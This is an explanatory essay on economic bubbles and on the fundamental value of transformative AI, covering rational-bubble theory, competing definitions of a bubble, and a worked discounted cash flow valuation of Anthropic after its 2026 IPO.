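# Economic bubbles and the fundamental value of transformative AI

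## What is being priced, and what it means to call the price too high

A bubble, in everyday speech, is a period when buyers pay far more for an asset than the income from it will ever be worth. British railway shares in the 1840s and internet shares in the late 1990s are the usual examples. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, investors, economists and central bankers have argued over whether shares in artificial intelligence companies are another. The argument is unusually hard to settle because expectations for AI differ so widely. Some people expect it to take over most paid human work, which could produce enough income to make even the prices of late 2026 look low. Others expect a useful technology with ordinary profits, or with none. Anyone who calls the price too high is therefore making a claim about how much these companies will earn, when they will earn it, and how much of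 it their owners will keep.

### What a share is worth

A share is part-ownership of a company, and gives its holder a claim on a proportional part of any cash the owners receive, whether through dividends, buybacks (the company purchases its own shares from holders) or a sale of the whole firm. The share price multiplied by the number of shares is the company's market capitalisation, which is usually what newspapers mean when they report what a company is "worth".

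Market capitalisation applies the price of the few shares that changed hands to all the others, a weakness that matters for AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. At that price the whole company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares in all, so buyers paid for roughly one share in eighteen. The $1.5 trillion figure values the rest at the same $83, though they were not sold in the offering.

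The owner of a share is ultimately buying free cash flow, the cash a company has left for its investors after costs, taxes and investment. Accounting profit spreads the cost of a data centre over the years the company will use it, while free cash flow deducts the whole cost in the year the company pays. A company in the middle of a building boom can therefore report healthy profits and have no cash to spare.

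Cash that arrives later is worth less than cash today. Suppose a reliable borrower will pay $100 in ten years. An investor who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than $61.39 for that promise, because $61.39 growing at 5% a year reaches $100 in ten years. An investor who requires 10% should pay no more than $38.55. Each of these sums is the present value of the $100 at that investor's discount rate, which is the yearly return the investor requires for waiting and for bearing risk. KTBB's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026) reported that ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.01% on 4 December 2026, so 5% was roughly the going rate for waiting alone. A buyer of risky shares would want more. The choice of rate matters more when the payment is further off. If the $100 arrives in thirty years, it is worth $23.14 today at 5% but only $5.73 at 10%.

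A company is a long string of such payments, and its value is their sum:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here Cₜ is the cash that investors expect in year t, and r is the discount rate. "Expect" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 counts as $100. Economists call V the asset's fundamental or intrinsic value. If the cash grows at a constant rate g for ever, the sum simplifies to C₁/(r − g). A company that will pay $10 next year, and 3% more each year after that, is worth $143 at a discount rate of 10% and $500 at 5%. The formula works only when r is larger than g, because otherwise the sum has no finite value.

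We can now define a bubble, in the everyday sense, a little more precisely as a price well above V. Economists have stricter definitions, which depend on whether buyers are counting on resale. But nobody can look up V the way they can look up a price. Two investors who agree on every published fact about a company can still disagree about how much cash it will generate in 2040, or about what return such a risky claim should earn.

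A later crash does not settle whether the price was too high. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000 tomorrow is fairly priced at $100, even though its owner will lose the full $100 nine times out of ten.

### A technology that might do most paid work

Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on output comparable to or larger than those of the Industrial Revolution. Software that could replace most office workers, combined with robots that could replace most other workers, would meet this definition, but software that only made every office worker 20% faster would not, however much money its makers earned.

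The formula above was made for companies like grocers and brewers. An analyst forecasts five or ten years of cash from past sales, assumes that the company will then grow no faster than the economy, and picks a discount rate based on how similar shares have behaved. Transformative AI undermines each of these steps. It has no past sales. Its suppliers might for a time grow far faster than any economy ever has, and if the economy sped up with them, interest rates would probably change too, so r would depend on the same event as the cash. The expected cash flow becomes an average over futures that have almost nothing in common. In one, the company sells useful software at thin margins, and in another it supplies a large part of the world's labour. A small change in the probability of the second future can change the average more than a more careful forecast of the first. A future of that kind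 might also bring new taxes or new property laws or, if the worst fears about AI come true, leave no shareholders alive to receive the cash.

### The layers of the industry

Money in the AI industry flows from users back towards the chip factories, and investors can buy shares at every stage. Applications are the products that people and businesses use, such as coding assistants, chatbots and robotaxis. Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the general-purpose models on which many of these products run, and charge for access. The developers rent much of their computing power from cloud and data-centre companies, including giants such as Microsoft and Amazon and specialists such as CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them. Nvidia, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) supply the chips, firms such as SK Hynix supply the memory, and server makers such as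 Dell build them into machines.

The boundaries between layers of the AI industry are loose. In the first days of December 2026, Amazon, a cloud company, and Nvidia, a chip company, both announced their own AI models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On the same day, AMD's shares rose 8.4% because Waymo, a robotaxi company, had chosen its processors, so a decision in the applications layer directly affected a chip maker's share price.

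One company's revenue in this chain is another's cost. A dollar that a user pays for a coding assistant may pass from the assistant's maker to a model developer, then to a cloud company, then to Nvidia, and count as revenue four times. Adding up the industry's revenues therefore exaggerates its size. Adding up free cash flows avoids this double counting, since each company has already subtracted what it paid its suppliers. Because of this chain, current chip sales also depend on someone's expectation of future application sales.

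### Prices at the end of 2026

Most of the figures below are market capitalisations from ABC News. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so its figure comes from a private funding round described in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The new money was less than 1% of the company's reported valuation, so of the four prices, this one is based on the least trading.

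| Company | Main AI layer | Value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $3.6 trillion | 19 November | ABC News |
| SpaceX | Models and data centres, beside rockets and satellites | about $1.95 trillion | 19 November | ABC News |
| Anthropic | Models | about $1.75 trillion | 19 November, at the close | ABC News |
| OpenAI | Models | $1.25 trillion | 6 November | Deutscher |

The shares that Anthropic sold at $83 opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17. Unless important news about its future profits arrived in those few hours, at most one of the three prices can have equalled fundamental value. The $83 was not quite a market price, because the banks that run a flotation tend to set the offer low enough to be sure of selling. Reports also differed on the company's total value at the close. *Anthropic closes first day of public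 trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used practically the same closing price as ABC News but gave a total $450 billion lower. The two totals imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares, most likely because the larger count includes shares that the company has promised, to employees for example, but not yet issued. By 30 November the price had risen to $106.45, its highest close up to then, according to *美股收评*, TMTPost's summary of the day's trading on Wall Street. On the larger count, that values the company at about $1.9 trillion.

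SpaceX went public in June 2026, raised about $75 billion and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $2.1 trillion. Only part of that value reflects what investors think AI is worth.

Nvidia's value moved the most. On 6 October its shares were at a record and the company was worth close to $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Even then its price relative to earnings was near its lowest in years, because profits had grown so fast. That ratio does not show whether such profits can last. Six weeks later the company was worth 40% less. Then its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over undisclosed relationships, got his job back, and Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in a single day, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). Adding that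 gain to the figure in the table gives roughly $4.5 trillion, but the shares fell again in December, and the company was probably worth nearer to $4 trillion early that month.

If price equals fundamental value, one man's return raised the present value of all Nvidia's future cash flows by about a quarter overnight. A defender of market prices can reply that investors had taken his departure as a sign of worse legal trouble to come, and that his return removed that fear. A sceptic will find it easier to believe that prices swing more than fundamental values do.

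### The autumn fall in technology shares

Other technology stocks fell along with Nvidia. On 2 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, closed 10% below its October peak. Traders call a fall of that size a correction, and this was the year's third, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch that investors had assumed for years that all AI spending was money well spent, and had begun to doubt it. The broader S&P 500 index was down only 4%, as Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026) recorded, while an index of chip makers had lost 7.2% on the previous Friday and another 3.4% that Monday. US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares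 close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Over November as a whole, the chip index fell 11.7%, TMTPost reported, and the Nasdaq Composite, which is broader than the Nasdaq-100, fell 3.8%.

Prices recovered somewhat around the turn of the month but dropped again on Friday 4 December. The S&P 500 closed down 1.5% at 7,297, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, Broadcom 7.9%, AMD 8% and CoreWeave 12.2%. Shares in the cloud company Oracle fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). However, more companies in the S&P 500 rose that day than fell.

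The valuation formula helps sort out the day's news. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter, which affects its expected cash and, through the supply chain, that of Oracle and CoreWeave. Weak employment figures pushed the ten-year bond yield down from 5.07% to 5.01%. A lower discount rate should have raised share prices slightly, so it cannot explain the fall. Nvidia was also late with its quarterly accounts because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). But AMD competes with Nvidia, so a scandal confined to Nvidia should have helped AMD. Instead, AMD fell just as far, which points to a wider doubt about how much customers will spend on AI chips. The fall does not show whether the old price or the new one was nearer to V.

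### Four quantities to estimate

To compare these prices with fundamental value, an analyst has to put numbers on four things. One is the size of the gains: how much extra output per year, written Gₜ, a transformative AI would bring. Another is the capture share, s, the fraction of that value which reaches the owners of the firms supplying the technology, after customers, workers, rivals and governments have had theirs. The discount rate is r, as before. And p is the probability that the transformation happens at all. Very roughly, the part of today's share prices that transformation could justify is

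p × [s × G₁/(1 + r) + s × G₂/(1 + r)² + …]

with the value of the companies in a more ordinary future to be added on top.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of AI producing gains of $10 trillion a year, starting in ten years and lasting forever. Suppose also that AI companies would capture 10% of those gains. At a discount rate of 10%, the prospect of transformation could justify about $0.85 trillion of value across all AI companies, which is less than half of Anthropic's market capitalisation. At a discount rate of 5%, it could justify $2.6 trillion, or $7.7 trillion if the companies captured 30% of the gains instead of 10%.

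## Definitions of a bubble, and when a price can exceed fundamental value

Suppose an analyst estimates all four quantities and concludes that a share is worth $100, but it trades at $120. An investor who planned to keep the share forever would not pay the extra $20, but one who planned to sell it next year might, if next year's buyer seemed likely to overpay by slightly more. Whether this plan can be sensible for everyone at once depends mostly on whether investors agree with each other. If they agree, it is sensible only under narrow conditions, but if they disagree, a price can exceed fundamental value quite easily.

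### The part of a price that rests on resale

Call the price P, the fundamental value F (the V of the earlier formula) and the difference between them B, the bubble component:

P = F + B

B cannot be just any number. An investor who requires a yearly return of r will pay today's price only if next year's dividend D and next year's resale price together come to 1 + r times as much:

(1 + r) × Pₜ = Dₜ₊₁ + Pₜ₊₁

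Fundamental value obeys the same rule, because it is the price the share would have if buyers cared only about its cash:

(1 + r) × Fₜ = Dₜ₊₁ + Fₜ₊₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the dividend:

(1 + r) × Bₜ = Bₜ₊₁

The bubble component pays no dividend, so its holders can earn their return only if it grows at exactly the rate r. When the future is uncertain, the same condition applies to the average value of Bₜ₊₁. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review of the theory by Gadi Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives this derivation. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson called such cases rational bubbles in 1982. Everyone who buys the share knows that it costs more than its dividends are worth but can still expect a fair return.

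A bubble that might burst has to grow faster while it lasts. If an asset pays $5 a year forever and investors require a 5% annual return, its fundamental value is 5/0.05, or $100. Suppose its price also includes a $20 bubble component, which has a 10% chance each year of dropping to zero and staying there. Investors need that $20 to be worth $21 on average after a year. Since it will be worth nothing in one case out of ten, it has to be worth 21/0.9, or $23.33, in the other nine. The bubble must therefore grow by about 16.7% a year until it bursts.

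This bubble has about a 35% chance of surviving for ten years. If it does, it will have grown to $93 and the price to $193, while the dividend will still be $5. A burst would then cut the price almost in half. The price also rises faster each year, from 2.8% in the first year to 7.4% in the tenth, because the bubble makes up a growing share of it.

### Why rational bubbles are hard to sustain

Anything that grows forever at a rate r will eventually outgrow anything that grows more slowly. Suppose that investors require a return r of 8% a year, the economy grows by 3% a year, and a bubble starts at 1% of GDP. The bubble will equal GDP after about 97 years. If it had a 10% chance of bursting each year, it would have to grow by 20% a year while it lasted to give investors the same expected return, and it would equal GDP after about 30 years.

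Long before that, nobody could afford to buy it, and investors can foresee this. If there will be no buyers in year 97, a buyer in year 96 will have nobody to sell to and will refuse to pay for the bubble too. The buyer in year 95 then has the same problem, and so on back to today. The same reasoning rules out a rational bubble on any asset with a known last day of trading.

Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, showed when a bubble can last. In his model, people save when they are young and sell their assets to the next generation when they are old, so there is always a new buyer. If the interest rate without a bubble would be above the economy's growth rate, no bubble can exist. If it would be positive but below the growth rate, bubbles up to a certain maximum size are possible. The largest possible bubble grows as fast as the economy, while smaller ones grow more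 slowly and eventually become negligible relative to it. Bubbles of any size divert savings from factories and machines, which raises the interest rate.

Besides low interest rates, a bubble requires the supply of the overpriced asset to stay limited. Otherwise, as Barlevy points out, people would create more of it, because they could sell it for more than they would have to pay out on it. AI shares do not fit this condition well. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $156 billion by selling shares between June and November 2026, although founding a rival to either company takes longer than issuing new shares.

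*Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (Santos and Woodford, 1997) extended earlier results ruling out rational bubbles to a much wider class of economies. *Rational Bubbles* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) explains the central theorem that if the present value of all the economy's future income is finite, no asset in positive supply can have a rational bubble. It follows that an asset whose dividends remain a significant fraction of total income cannot have one.

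Suppose AI companies will pay their owners 2% of world income every year forever. Their shares have a finite price, so those dividends have a finite present value. World income is fifty times those dividends, so its present value is also finite, and the theorem applies. It is therefore hard to claim both that AI profits will permanently be a large part of the world economy and that AI shares contain a rational bubble. A rational bubble is easier to reconcile with a pessimistic forecast in which AI dividends shrink relative to the rest of the economy.

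Hirano and Toda also use a result from the economist Luigi Montrucchio that, in an economy without uncertainty, an asset has a rational bubble only if its yearly dividend yields, D/P, add up to a finite sum over the whole future. This requires its price to grow without limit relative to its dividends. A share whose price settles permanently at a hundred times its dividend has no rational bubble, so a high price-to-dividend ratio alone does not establish one.

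### Economies in which a bubble is unavoidable

For most of this literature's history, economists asked whether a bubble was possible. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, argue that in some economies there is no other outcome. Their condition involves three growth factors:

R < G_d < G

G is the growth of the economy, and G_d is the growth of the asset's dividends. R is the interest rate people would face if they could not trade with each other. This rate can be very low when everyone wants to save.

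The proof assumes that there is no bubble and derives a contradiction. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year, dividends grow by 2%, and R corresponds to 1%. Without a bubble, the asset's price can grow only as fast as its dividends, so it becomes tiny compared with the economy. Savers are then in nearly the same position as they would be without the asset, and the interest rate falls towards 1%. But at that rate, dividends growing by 2% a year have an infinite present value. No price can be infinite, so there must be a bubble. One of the paper's examples is an economy in which knowledge industries grow faster than farming. Wages rise quickly and land rents slowly, but workers still have to put their savings somewhere, so land prices rise with wages, faster than rents.

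Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, apply the argument to shares in companies that develop a widely useful technology, such as AI. While the technology raises the productivity of some inputs faster than others, share prices outgrow dividends. When the technology matures, growth evens out and the bubble collapses completely. Investors know this will happen, but not when. A higher yearly chance of collapse shortens the bubble's expected life but does not prevent it. The bubble can do some good, because companies sell shares at inflated prices to pay for research, and the resulting knowledge remains after the crash.

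But the model requires investors to have a relative risk aversion below one. Someone with a value of exactly one would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved everything they owned, and someone with a lower value would take the bet. The people in the model are saving for old age, and it is hard to believe that many real savers would accept such a bet.

Whether a bubble forms also depends on initial conditions. Tirole claimed in 1985 that bubbles were unavoidable under much the same condition on interest and growth rates. *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (Pham and Toda, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the economy starts with very little capital, and the asset pays such large dividends that buying it uses up savings that would otherwise have gone into production. Capital dwindles, the interest rate rises without limit, and no bubble forms. Tirole's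 claim holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the dividends are small enough. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) gives more general conditions under which bubbles are certain or impossible.

These corrections come partly from Toda himself and don't overturn the main theorem. A more basic objection is that every rational bubble needs an endless future, and Barlevy doubts that investors distinguish between an endless future and a very long one. He describes a 2016 test by Stefano Giglio and colleagues that used houses in Britain and Singapore, where some buyers own their home outright and others hold a lease that runs for several hundred years. The rent from a house after the year 2400 or so has almost no present value, so the two kinds of ownership have nearly the same fundamental value. But leases end, so only outright ownership could carry a rational bubble, and if there were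 one, outright ownership should cost more. It did not, even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s, which is strong evidence against rational bubbles in those two markets. Nobody can run the same test on Nvidia, because its shares have no long-lease version to compare with.

### Disagreement and resale

So far we have assumed that every investor has the same information and expectations. The assumption matters because rational traders will not speculate against each other unless they start with different beliefs or use the market as insurance, as Tirole (1982) showed in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*. Investors in AI plainly start with different beliefs.

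In a simple example with no interest, a share will pay either $100 or nothing in two years. The company will publish sales figures in one year, and everyone thinks good and bad figures are equally likely. Group A considers the figures very informative, and thinks the chance of success will be 80% after good figures and 20% after bad ones. Group B considers them uninformative, and thinks the chance will be 50% either way. Both groups therefore expect the share to pay $50 on average. But Group A will pay $80 for it after good figures, and Group B will still pay $50 after bad ones. If each group is rich enough to buy all the shares, an owner can sell next year for $80 or $50, with equal probability. The share is therefore worth $65 today, $15 more than anyone expects it to pay out.

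Short sellers could narrow the gap. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later for less. After good figures, members of Group B would think the $80 share is worth only $50. If enough of them sold borrowed shares, the price would fall. When borrowing shares is expensive, risky or forbidden, Group B can only decline to buy, and the price depends on Group A alone.

Michael Harrison and David Kreps described this mechanism in 1978. The investors in their model never change their minds, which seems unreasonable when dividends arrive every year and provide evidence of who is right. Stephen Morris (1996) let such investors learn. Under certain conditions, the price still began above every investor's own estimate, even though their beliefs eventually converged on the truth. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong built a similar model in 2003, in which the disagreement comes from overconfidence,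 which Harrison and Kreps's model did not require. Investors receive equally reliable information about a company, but each believes that their own is better.

Barlevy, who reviews all three models, argues that rational people can start out with different beliefs about something that has never happened. Transformative AI is a clear example. The profits that would correct a mistaken belief about it may also be decades away, so investors could disagree for a long time.

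This kind of bubble does not need an endless future, since the one in the example ends after two years. It can also end when more shares come onto the market. Harrison Hong and colleagues (2006) noted that internet shares fell around 2000 as company insiders became free to sell. In their model, the most optimistic investors are unwilling to put everything into one sector, so less optimistic investors must buy some of the extra shares, and they will do so only at a lower price. Anthropic's flotation covered only a small fraction of its shares. If disagreement is holding up its price, the price could fall when the owners of the rest start to sell.

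Private information can have a similar effect. In a 2012 model by Antonio Doblas-Madrid, which Barlevy also describes, technology shares rise while a new technology improves. Once its potential is exhausted, investors find out one after another. An investor who knows that the shares are overpriced may keep them for a while, hoping to sell to somebody who has not found out yet. Buyers still come forward because some sellers need cash and will accept a low price. Every investor can know that the shares are overpriced without any of them knowing that all the others know.

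Borrowed money can also raise prices above fundamental value, as Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed in 2000. For example, a fund might borrow $60, interest-free, to buy a share that is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. Half the time the fund gains $40, and half the time it defaults and the lender bears the loss. The fund can therefore expect a profit even though it paid $10 more than the share's expected value of $50. This can happen only if lenders cannot tell what their borrowers are buying, or cannot stop them.

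### What Stiglitz, Kindleberger and Fama call a bubble

Some arguments about AI bubbles are about what the word means. The definition used here so far is close to Joseph Stiglitz's 1990 definition. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) summarises his view as saying that an asset has a bubble component if its price is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and not because of fundamentals. The historian Charles Kindleberger, whose book on financial crises appeared in 1978, used the word to mean a rapid and unsustainable rise in price that eventually collapses. Eugene Fama, who has long defended the view that prices reflect available information, said in his Nobel lecture that most people who used the word had in mind "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

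The two numerical examples above show how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | The $120 asset with a bubble component of $20 | The $65 share that everyone expects to pay $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz: the price rests on expected resale | Bubble | Bubble |
| Kindleberger: a steep, unsustainable rise, then a collapse | Bubble only if it soars and then bursts | Bubble only if it soars and then collapses |
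| Fama: a predictable fall | No bubble, as the expected return is always 5% | Bubble, as owners lose $15 on average in the second year |

The average loss is $15 whichever group is right. If Group A is right, Group B pays $50 after bad figures for a share worth $20. If Group B is right, Group A pays $80 after good figures for a share worth $50. In either case, the buyer overpays by $30 half the time. Fama's word "irrational" is harder to apply, since both groups may have reasoned well from different starting points.

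Researchers can test Fama's definition by checking whether some signal forecasts low returns, but it leaves out rational bubbles. Kindleberger's definition fits the famous episodes best, but it is of little use to anyone who has to decide before the collapse, especially since many steep rises never collapse. Of 40 booms in American industries that Robin Greenwood and colleagues identified, only 21 ended in a crash within two years.

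Even specialists define "bubble" differently. Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang published a well-known model of "stock price bubbles" in 2018, and Hirano and Toda proved that every share price in it equals fundamental value. Miao and Wang (2025), in *Responses to "Toward Bubble Clarity"*, replied that the dispute was semantic and that they had deliberately gone beyond the traditional definition. Their bubble component includes a liquidity premium, the extra value an asset has because it helps its owner raise money.

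On his blog econjared, the former White House economist Jared Bernstein defines a bubble as investment in an asset that stays out of proportion to the profit the asset could plausibly generate. He and a co-author judged that AI was more likely than not in a bubble, because the largest technology companies were paying for data centres with profits from advertising, cloud services and shopping. By this definition, there could be a bubble even if shares were fairly priced, because investors might already have allowed for the billions a company would waste on AI. Others describe an earnings bubble, in which shares look cheap relative to profits that cannot last.

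### The joint-hypothesis problem

To apply any definition of a bubble that refers to fundamental value, someone has to estimate that value. Fama's best-known objection is that a test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model the researcher used to estimate the right price. If the price differs from the estimate, either the price or the model may be wrong.

For the asset that pays $5 a year and trades at $120, an analyst who uses a discount rate of 5% will report a bubble of $20. But the asset is worth $120 if investors require a return of only 4.17%, or if they require 5% and expect the payments to grow by 0.83% a year. Someone who sees only the price and this year's payment cannot tell these three cases apart. Santos and Woodford (1995) noted in an earlier version of their paper that a limited sample can hardly reveal the features of the data that determine whether a price contains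 a rational bubble.

A natural reply is that this objection could be made about any price. If a researcher can always justify a price by choosing another discount rate, then even the price of a Dutch tulip bulb in 1637 could not count as wrong. The claim that prices equal fundamental value would then be compatible with any outcome.

The reply succeeds against anyone who uses the joint-hypothesis problem to show that prices are right, because an inability to measure fundamental value is no more evidence for the market than against it. The problem remains even if its consequences are unwelcome, but it is less sweeping than the reply implies. Researchers can sometimes avoid estimating fundamental value by comparing two assets whose fundamental values must be nearly equal. The test with long leases did this, but it could detect only one kind of bubble, since optimism about housing would have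 raised the prices of both leases and outright ownership.

They can also ask how extreme a model's assumptions would have to be to justify the price. If nobody can make a good case for a discount rate outside the range from 4% to 6%, an asset that pays a steady $5 a year is worth between $83 and $125, so a price of $120 can be argued for but $300 is too high. Fama's objection is therefore stronger when the range of defensible values is wider. That range may be narrow enough to show that a water company is overpriced, but it is very wide for AI. In the earlier illustration with a 20% chance of transformation, changing only the discount rate and the capture share raised the justified value ninefold.

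Wang and Chen accept that they cannot avoid the problem for AI shares. They propose tracking the gap between price and estimated value alongside other evidence, such as explosive price rises and weak sales. Several signs together are more persuasive than one. But if the estimate leaves out something important, such as a small chance of enormous profits, the gap will persist for years without any bubble. Fast-rising prices and weak current sales would not expose the error, because we would expect to see both if that chance were growing.

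Barlevy makes a more modest case for the concept by comparing it to an economy's potential output. Central banks cannot observe potential output either, and they constantly argue about it, but they still find it useful to know what they should do if output exceeds it.

### Judging a price in advance and afterwards

One can judge a price against the cash that people could reasonably expect given the information they had at the time, or against the cash that actually arrived. A price that was reasonable on the information available can turn out to have been too high, and one that was too high on that information can turn out to be justified by the cash that arrives.

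A company's shares might resemble the ticket described earlier. Each share has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 if the company's technology succeeds and is otherwise worth nothing, so its fundamental value is $100. Promising early results raise the chance to 50% and the price to $500. Then the technology fails and the price drops to zero. A chart of the share price would look like a bubble, even though the price always equalled fundamental value. Hirano and colleagues cite two models, by Joseph Zeira (1999) and by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2009), in which share prices soar and collapse in this way because investors are learning about a new technology.

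Suppose somebody had paid $300 at the start, when the chance of success was 10%, and the technology succeeded. The buyer would have more than tripled their money but still overpaid. Likewise, if AI transforms the economy and makes the shareholders of 2026 rich, that will not show that they paid a fair price.

Bernstein writes on econjared that "you can't be sure it's a bubble until it pops", but one cannot be sure afterwards either. If buyers gave each of a hundred separate gambles a 10% chance of success and only one succeeded, they were almost certainly too hopeful. But whether AI transforms the whole economy is a single gamble, so the outcome provides little evidence about what the odds were.

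The reason prices fell can be better evidence of a bubble than how far they fell. If AI shares collapsed because the technology ran into an obstacle that no researcher had foreseen, the earlier prices might have been fair. But if the cause was that customers' published budgets had never been large enough to pay for the chips, investors could have known at the time that prices were too high.

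## Valuing a single AI company from its expected cash flows

Anthropic's initial public offering gave analysts a reason to estimate its fundamental value and published accounts to work from. Their estimates in October and November 2026 ranged from $144 billion to about $1.5 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, published one of the more detailed estimates in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). He used discounted cash flow valuation, which applies the present-value formula year by year, and arrived at $1.48 trillion, close to the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares three weeks later.

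### What Anthropic's accounts contain

*Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after growing 144% in the second.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power it rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

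The net loss was far larger, at $104 billion over nine months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, it recorded the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion.

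Damodaran puts the operating loss for that half-year at over $8 billion, but the filing shows $693 million. He seems to have started from the net loss of $80.7 billion and removed only a $72 billion charge for the notes, which would leave in other non-operating costs. The difference barely affects his valuation because almost none of the value comes from 2026.

The computing commitments matter more. By early November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) reports that a later filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so much of this spending will appear in its accounts as a running cost. A forecast of its profit margin therefore depends largely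 on how much revenue it can earn from computing power it has already agreed to pay for.

### Ten years of cash flow

Damodaran's valuation uses expected yearly revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, with a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion, according to Zhitong Caijing, a Chinese financial news service. His central forecast for this one company is about four times the yearly revenue of all AI products and services in November 2026, which *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) estimates at about $250 billion.

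He assumes an operating margin of 27.5%, which means 27.5 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after running costs but before interest and tax. On $1 trillion of revenue, Anthropic's operating profit would be $275 billion, or $206 billion after tax at a rate of 25%. New Constructs, a stock research firm, puts Nvidia's latest annual operating profit at $184 billion after tax.

The company must also invest to grow, and Damodaran's sales-to-capital ratio of 3 means that it must invest $1 for every $3 it adds to its yearly revenue. This is a small investment for an AI company, and it makes sense only because other companies own most of the data centres.

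His discount rate is 9.74%, the company's cost of capital, which is an average of the returns its shareholders and lenders require. A dollar that arrives in 2036 is therefore worth about 39 cents today (1/1.0974¹⁰).

These inputs aren't enough to determine a value, so the figures below also use illustrative assumptions, which should not be attributed to Damodaran. In this example, revenue is $55 billion in 2026 and rises by $94.5 billion a year until it reaches $1 trillion. The operating margin rises from zero to 27.5% in equal steps, and profit is taxed at 25%.

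| Billions of dollars | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 149.5 | 433.0 | 716.5 | 1,000.0 |
| Operating profit | 4.1 | 47.6 | 137.9 | 275.0 |
| Profit after tax | 3.1 | 35.7 | 103.4 | 206.3 |
| Investment | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Free cash flow | −28.4 | 4.2 | 71.9 | 174.8 |
| Present value | −25.9 | 2.9 | 37.5 | 69.0 |

In 2027 the company earns $3.1 billion after tax but has to invest $31.5 billion to support its growth, so it uses up $28.4 billion of its cash. Free cash flow turns positive only in 2030. The present values of all ten years' free cash flows add up to about $206 billion, roughly a seventh of $1.48 trillion.

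### The years after 2036

Most of the value must therefore come from cash that arrives after the forecast ends. Analysts usually value all those later years at once with the constant-growth formula, C/(r − g), and call the result the terminal value.

If growth after 2036 is 3% a year, profit after tax in 2037 would be $212 billion and investment $10 billion, leaving $202 billion of free cash flow. Dividing this by 0.0974 − 0.03 gives a terminal value of about $3.0 trillion at the end of 2036, which is worth $1.19 trillion today. Adding the $206 billion from the first ten years and the $132 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 gives a total of $1.52 trillion.

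This is close to Damodaran's answer, but many other sets of assumptions would come just as close. Changing one input at a time is more useful because it shows how much each one affects the total.

| Input | Less favourable | Value of the company | More favourable | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | $200 billion | $0.43 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.21 trillion |
| Operating margin in 2036 | 20% | $1.07 trillion | 35% | $1.97 trillion |
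| Cost of capital | 10.74% | $1.26 trillion | 8.74% | $1.88 trillion |
| Growth after 2036 | 2% | $1.38 trillion | 4% | $1.72 trillion |

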